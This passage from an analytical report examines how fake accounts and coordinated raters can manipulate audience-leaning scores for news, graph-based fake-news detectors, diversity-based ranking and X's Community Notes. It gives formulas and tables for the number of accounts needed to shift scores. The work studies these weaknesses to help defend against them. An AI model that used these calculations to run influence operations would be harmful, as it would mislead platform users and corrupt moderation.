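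Grouping outlets by the sharers they have in common, as Samory and colleagues did, avoids the problem because it doesn't require estimating any user's leaning. A researcher could delete the usernames after counting and label the groups using a few outlets whose politics are known. However, the groups might not correspond to left and right.

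## Can the signal be manipulated?

Anyone who controls enough accounts can change an article's audience score. Suppose 23 people share an article (the average in Li and Goldwasser's data) and their leanings average −0.5. If 12 false accounts that look fully right-wing then share it too, the score becomes

(23 × −0.5 + 12 × 1) / 35 = +0.01

The article now seems to have a mixed audience, although its real audience is the same as before. In general, moving the average of n genuine shares from m to a target t takes

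k = n(t − m) / (1 − t)

false accounts at +1. For an article that starts at −0.5:

| Genuine shares | False accounts to reach −0.4 | To reach 0 | To reach +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 12 | 46 |
| 100 | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 715 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The number of false accounts needed to shift an article's score grows in proportion to its genuine shares, so popular articles are much harder to manipulate. But most articles get fewer than 100 public shares on Facebook, and for those, 50 false accounts would be enough to change a score from −0.5 to 0.

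Combining an article's score with its outlet's score, as described earlier for articles with few shares, protects only slightly against manipulation. With the values used there for the New York Times, the 12 false accounts still move the combined estimate from −0.52 to −0.11.

### Medians, caps and weights

A median can resist false accounts better than an average, depending on how the genuine sharers are spread. If the 23 genuine sharers are spaced evenly between −0.8 and −0.2, the 12 false accounts move the median only from −0.50 to −0.34. The median can't rise above −0.2 until there are as many false accounts as genuine ones.

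The median is a poor choice if the data record only a party for each person. Suppose 17 of the 23 sharers are on the left (−1) and six are on the right (+1), for an average of −0.48. The median is −1, and the same 12 false accounts move it to +1.

Capping each account at one share limits heavy sharers but does nothing against 12 separate accounts.

Weighting accounts by their history makes new accounts less useful to an attacker. If a new account counts a tenth as much as an established one, moving the article's score to zero takes 115 new accounts. But an attacker can wait for accounts to age or buy old ones, and the weighting also reduces the influence of genuine newcomers.

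Scores such as DomainDemo's are harder to manipulate, because a false account would have to match a real voter and the panel is closed to new accounts. False accounts could still influence the score indirectly by spreading an article to panel members who then share it.

### Attacks on sharing graphs

A classifier that uses a sharing graph can be misled even if nobody adds a share to the article in question, because it also uses what else the article's sharers have shared. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, tested this on detectors of false news. They used Twitter data on stories that PolitiFact and Gossipcop had fact-checked, and simulated an attacker who controls three kinds of account:

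- Bots had shared only one story before.
- "Cyborgs", which people and software run together, had shared more than ten.
- Paid "crowd workers" had shared more than 20, all of them true.

For the PolitiFact data, the attacker had 100 bots, 50 cyborgs and 20 crowd workers. For the larger Gossipcop data, the numbers were 1,000, 500 and 100. The attacker could add shares but not delete any, and knew what type of network the detector used but not its internal settings. In the main test, a learning algorithm chose which shares to add, and Wang and colleagues compared the results with adding shares at random.

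They tested three types of detector: a graph convolutional network (GCN), a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE. Li and Goldwasser used a GCN. A GAT also learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE keeps an article's own description separate from its neighbours'.

| False stories misclassified after the attack | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, random shares | 45% | 14% | 13% |
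| PolitiFact, chosen shares | 92% | 33% | 28% |
| Gossipcop, random shares | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| Gossipcop, chosen shares | 64% | 21% | 36% |

These figures overstate how often the attack changed a classification, because they include stories that the detector would have got wrong anyway. Before any attack, the detectors misclassified 12% to 20% of all stories. But the GCN's figures are still far too high for ordinary errors to explain. Wang and colleagues say the GCN is vulnerable because it averages across neighbours, and a few extreme neighbours can distort the average, as in the example with 12 false accounts.

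Per account, the crowd workers did the most damage. Weighting accounts by their history could therefore backfire, because it gives more influence to accounts with a long record of sharing reliable news. Wang and colleagues advise platforms to watch seemingly good accounts as closely as bots, and to look at everything an account shares.

Stories with few shares were the most vulnerable. In a test attack that used only crowd workers, the GCN misclassified 30% of PolitiFact's false stories with fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with at least 100. The corresponding rates were 16% and 3% for the GAT, and 21% and 3% for GraphSAGE. Some of this difference may have existed before the attack, because a detector has less information about a story that few people have shared.

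Later attacks need less knowledge of the detector or do more damage. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) describes one that works on detectors built from different kinds of graph, so an attacker doesn't need to know which kind a platform uses. The attack in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) takes account of the communities of users and posts around each target, and was 16.7% more effective on average than the best earlier attacks. Retraining detectors on examples of this attack improved their robustness by 41.5% on average, but may help less against attacks unlike those examples.

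All three studies tested detectors of false news, so they don't show how easily an attacker could mislead a classifier of political leaning. Li and Goldwasser's classifier has two of the same weak points, since it is a GCN and its articles have few sharers. It still performed well when links were missing, but false links could do more harm.

### Coordinated sharing in practice

Campaigns already use coordinated sharing, in which accounts that appear independent act together to push the same links. Researchers have found networks of Facebook pages, groups and public profiles that shared the same political articles within a very short time of one another. Some were openly political, while others posed as entertainment pages.

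Such networks can be large, and they adapt when platforms act against them. Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts*, describe 26 Facebook pages they found while studying COVID-19 misinformation in Italy. Together they had close to six million subscribers, though one person may subscribe to several pages. The pages published more than 18,000 posts a month, about 23 per page per day.

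Many methods for finding coordinated networks look for accounts that post the same link at nearly the same time. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) points out that timing is "trivially easy to change" and instead uses regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share. It applies this method to 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 popular pages that had mentioned leading US politicians.

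*The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) looked for accounts that shared suspiciously similar sets of websites. On Twitter, the likely coordinated accounts concentrated on a few low-credibility sites, such as Breitbart and the Gateway Pundit. On Facebook, they included pages of radio stations belonging to Salem Media Group and verified pages affiliated with the Media Research Center, some with millions of followers. Pages that openly belong to one organisation can coordinate without deceiving anyone.

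Detecting coordination this way also conflicts with the idea behind audience scores, which is that people with the same politics tend to share the same sites. A filter that removes accounts for sharing similar sites will remove some of the most informative genuine users. If the filter is too lenient, 26 pages with one owner count as 26 independent sharers.

### False accounts and AI

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026), 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy. If 200 accounts that looked right-wing each shared an article with 400 genuine shares, they could move its score from −0.5 to zero.

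DiResta, who used to investigate such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns that evidence of a network's effort doesn't show that it had an impact. In 2022, Twitter released data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes.

However, a campaign that nobody notices can still manipulate an audience score. Unless the score weights accounts by reach or history, a share from an account with no followers counts as much as any other.

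DiResta does not report whether AI ran the 200,000 accounts. AI would be most useful for giving each false account a believable past. The tests on Reddit users showed that language models can recognise partisans from their comments on non-political forums, so the models can presumably imitate the same cues. Software that estimates an account's politics from its posts would then assign the account whatever leaning its owner chose.

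### When a platform acts on the signal

A publisher gains little by manipulating its audience score as long as only researchers use it. If a platform uses these scores to decide what people see, a better score brings the publisher more readers, so paying for fake accounts becomes worthwhile.

*Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the political diversity of a site's audience to help rank news. The study combined the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans, who had placed themselves on a seven-point partisan scale, with reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. A site's popularity was almost unrelated to its reliability (a correlation of 0.03). The political diversity of its visitors correlated more strongly with reliability (0.38, after allowing for the visitors' average partisanship).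 This relationship was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican visitors than for those with mostly Democratic ones.

The researchers then added diversity to a standard recommendation algorithm, which suggests sites that people with similar habits visit. The sites it ranked highest became more trustworthy, with only a small loss of relevance. They tested the ranking only on sites that each person had visited, so the result doesn't show how people would react to unfamiliar ones.

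Bhadani and colleagues measure diversity by variance, so a one-sided site could look much more diverse by adding relatively few false accounts. Suppose all 100 visitors to a site are at 7, the Republican end of the scale, so the variance is 0. If ten false accounts at 1 join them, the average falls only from 7 to 6.5, but the variance rises to 3.0. A site with equal numbers of visitors at all seven points has a variance of 4.

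The researchers argue that diversity is harder to manipulate than engagement if a platform can detect inauthentic partisan accounts. They expect the major platforms to do this easily, but a bot farm of 200,000 accounts is a reason to doubt that. Their own data avoided the problem because they came from a recruited survey panel, which strangers can't simply join.

Other recommenders would place individual readers in a political space. In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) start from nine typical users, one for each group in a Pew Research Center classification of the American public. They describe every other user by their distance from each of the nine, based on the articles they have read. Their system recommends articles from users whose biases are far from the reader's. They found that it offered more varied views on the topics people read about, and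 matched their political tolerance better than standard methods did.

This study is an early test because it simulated users from survey answers and gave each article its outlet's rating. An attacker could also exploit such a system. Fake accounts with left-wing reading histories could get articles recommended to conservatives because the two groups seem so far apart.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

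X's Community Notes, which Meta and TikTok have adapted, is the largest system that acts on users' inferred positions. Users write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful.

The core algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

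μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

- μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, about 0.17.
- i_u is how lenient the user is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, whatever the rater's views.
- f_u and f_n are the user's and the note's positions on a single scale.

The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule that a note is published if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and +0.5.

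Suppose a note's raters are all equally lenient (i_u = 0), with half on the left (f_u = −0.5) and half on the right (f_u = +0.5). If the left half rate it helpful and the right half don't, the best fit is i_n = 0.33 and f_n = −1, and the note stays hidden. Another 1,000 left-wing raters who like it would not change these values, though they would push a simple average towards "helpful". If both halves rate it helpful, i_n is 0.83 and the note appears. The real algorithm also penalises large values, which lowers these figures.

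The scale seems to measure politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared it with positions estimated from whom X users follow. The scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries studied. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of the scale, and about 95% of the notes on posts by Democratic members were on the other.

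Requiring agreement has a cost when a subject divides people, even if nobody cheats. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes about elections were less likely to appear than notes in general:

| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

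By comparison, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation.

The problem continued in 2026. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that a candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One post with the claim had 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote corrections, but raters couldn't agree on them, so none appeared. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a NewsGuard study in which 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections had no visible note.

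*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six AI notewriters run by X itself now dominate the Community Notes programme. More notes don't help if raters can't agree on them.

### Can organised raters get around it?

Organised raters can try to get a note displayed that would otherwise stay hidden, but they need accounts that appear to disagree with one another. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, tested how many ratings this would take. The team only simulated the attack, using real notes and ratings up to January 2025.

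Of the notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The figure was 7.0% when the researchers limited the false accounts to positions their simulated accounts had reached. No note with a score low enough to count as "not helpful" could pass with so few added ratings. The researchers estimated that the accounts and ratings for one note would cost about $30. A low score doesn't mean a note is wrong, since accurate notes on divisive subjects get low scores too.

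These figures apply only to the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side. Selvam and colleagues don't report how many notes would get past all these checks. Four of them work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system unusually well but also have an interest in its reputation.

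X added another defence as a result of the study. It now asks a sample of contributors to rate notes, and withholds a note if their ratings give a very different score from everyone's ratings combined. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them about, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. A recruited survey panel is hard to infiltrate for the same reason.

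Blocking a note is easier in one respect, because organised raters only have to prevent agreement. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters deliberately voted down helpful notes that leaned one way. When about 20% of raters did this, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% could be enough.

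Five percent of X's 1.15 million raters is about 58,000 accounts, each of which must have a verified phone number and be at least six months old. That seems to be more than most campaigns could obtain. But the simulation spread hostile raters randomly across all notes, whereas real ones can concentrate on a few.

A small group seems to have done this during Britain's 2024 election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five X accounts that worked together to remove notes from posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected, and often wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed. Notes on 84 posts disappeared at an unusually high rate. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections to the notes were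 correct. Notes on election posts also tend to lose broad support even without a campaign against them, so it is uncertain how many of the removals the five accounts caused.

A few accounts could plausibly manipulate the signal, because a few people do much of the rating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the Community Notes algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 visible notes, 4,587 (3%) would have disappeared. These ten raters may be honest, but the most active tenth of raters were more partisan than the rest. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each rater's influence or giving the most active raters less weight.

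X's new sampling check does little against people who vote notes down. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can withhold a note that organised raters have voted up, but it can't restore one they have voted down. X also searches for accounts that rate alike and can discard their ratings. This is more useful against down-voting, but five accounts leave a much weaker pattern than 58,000.
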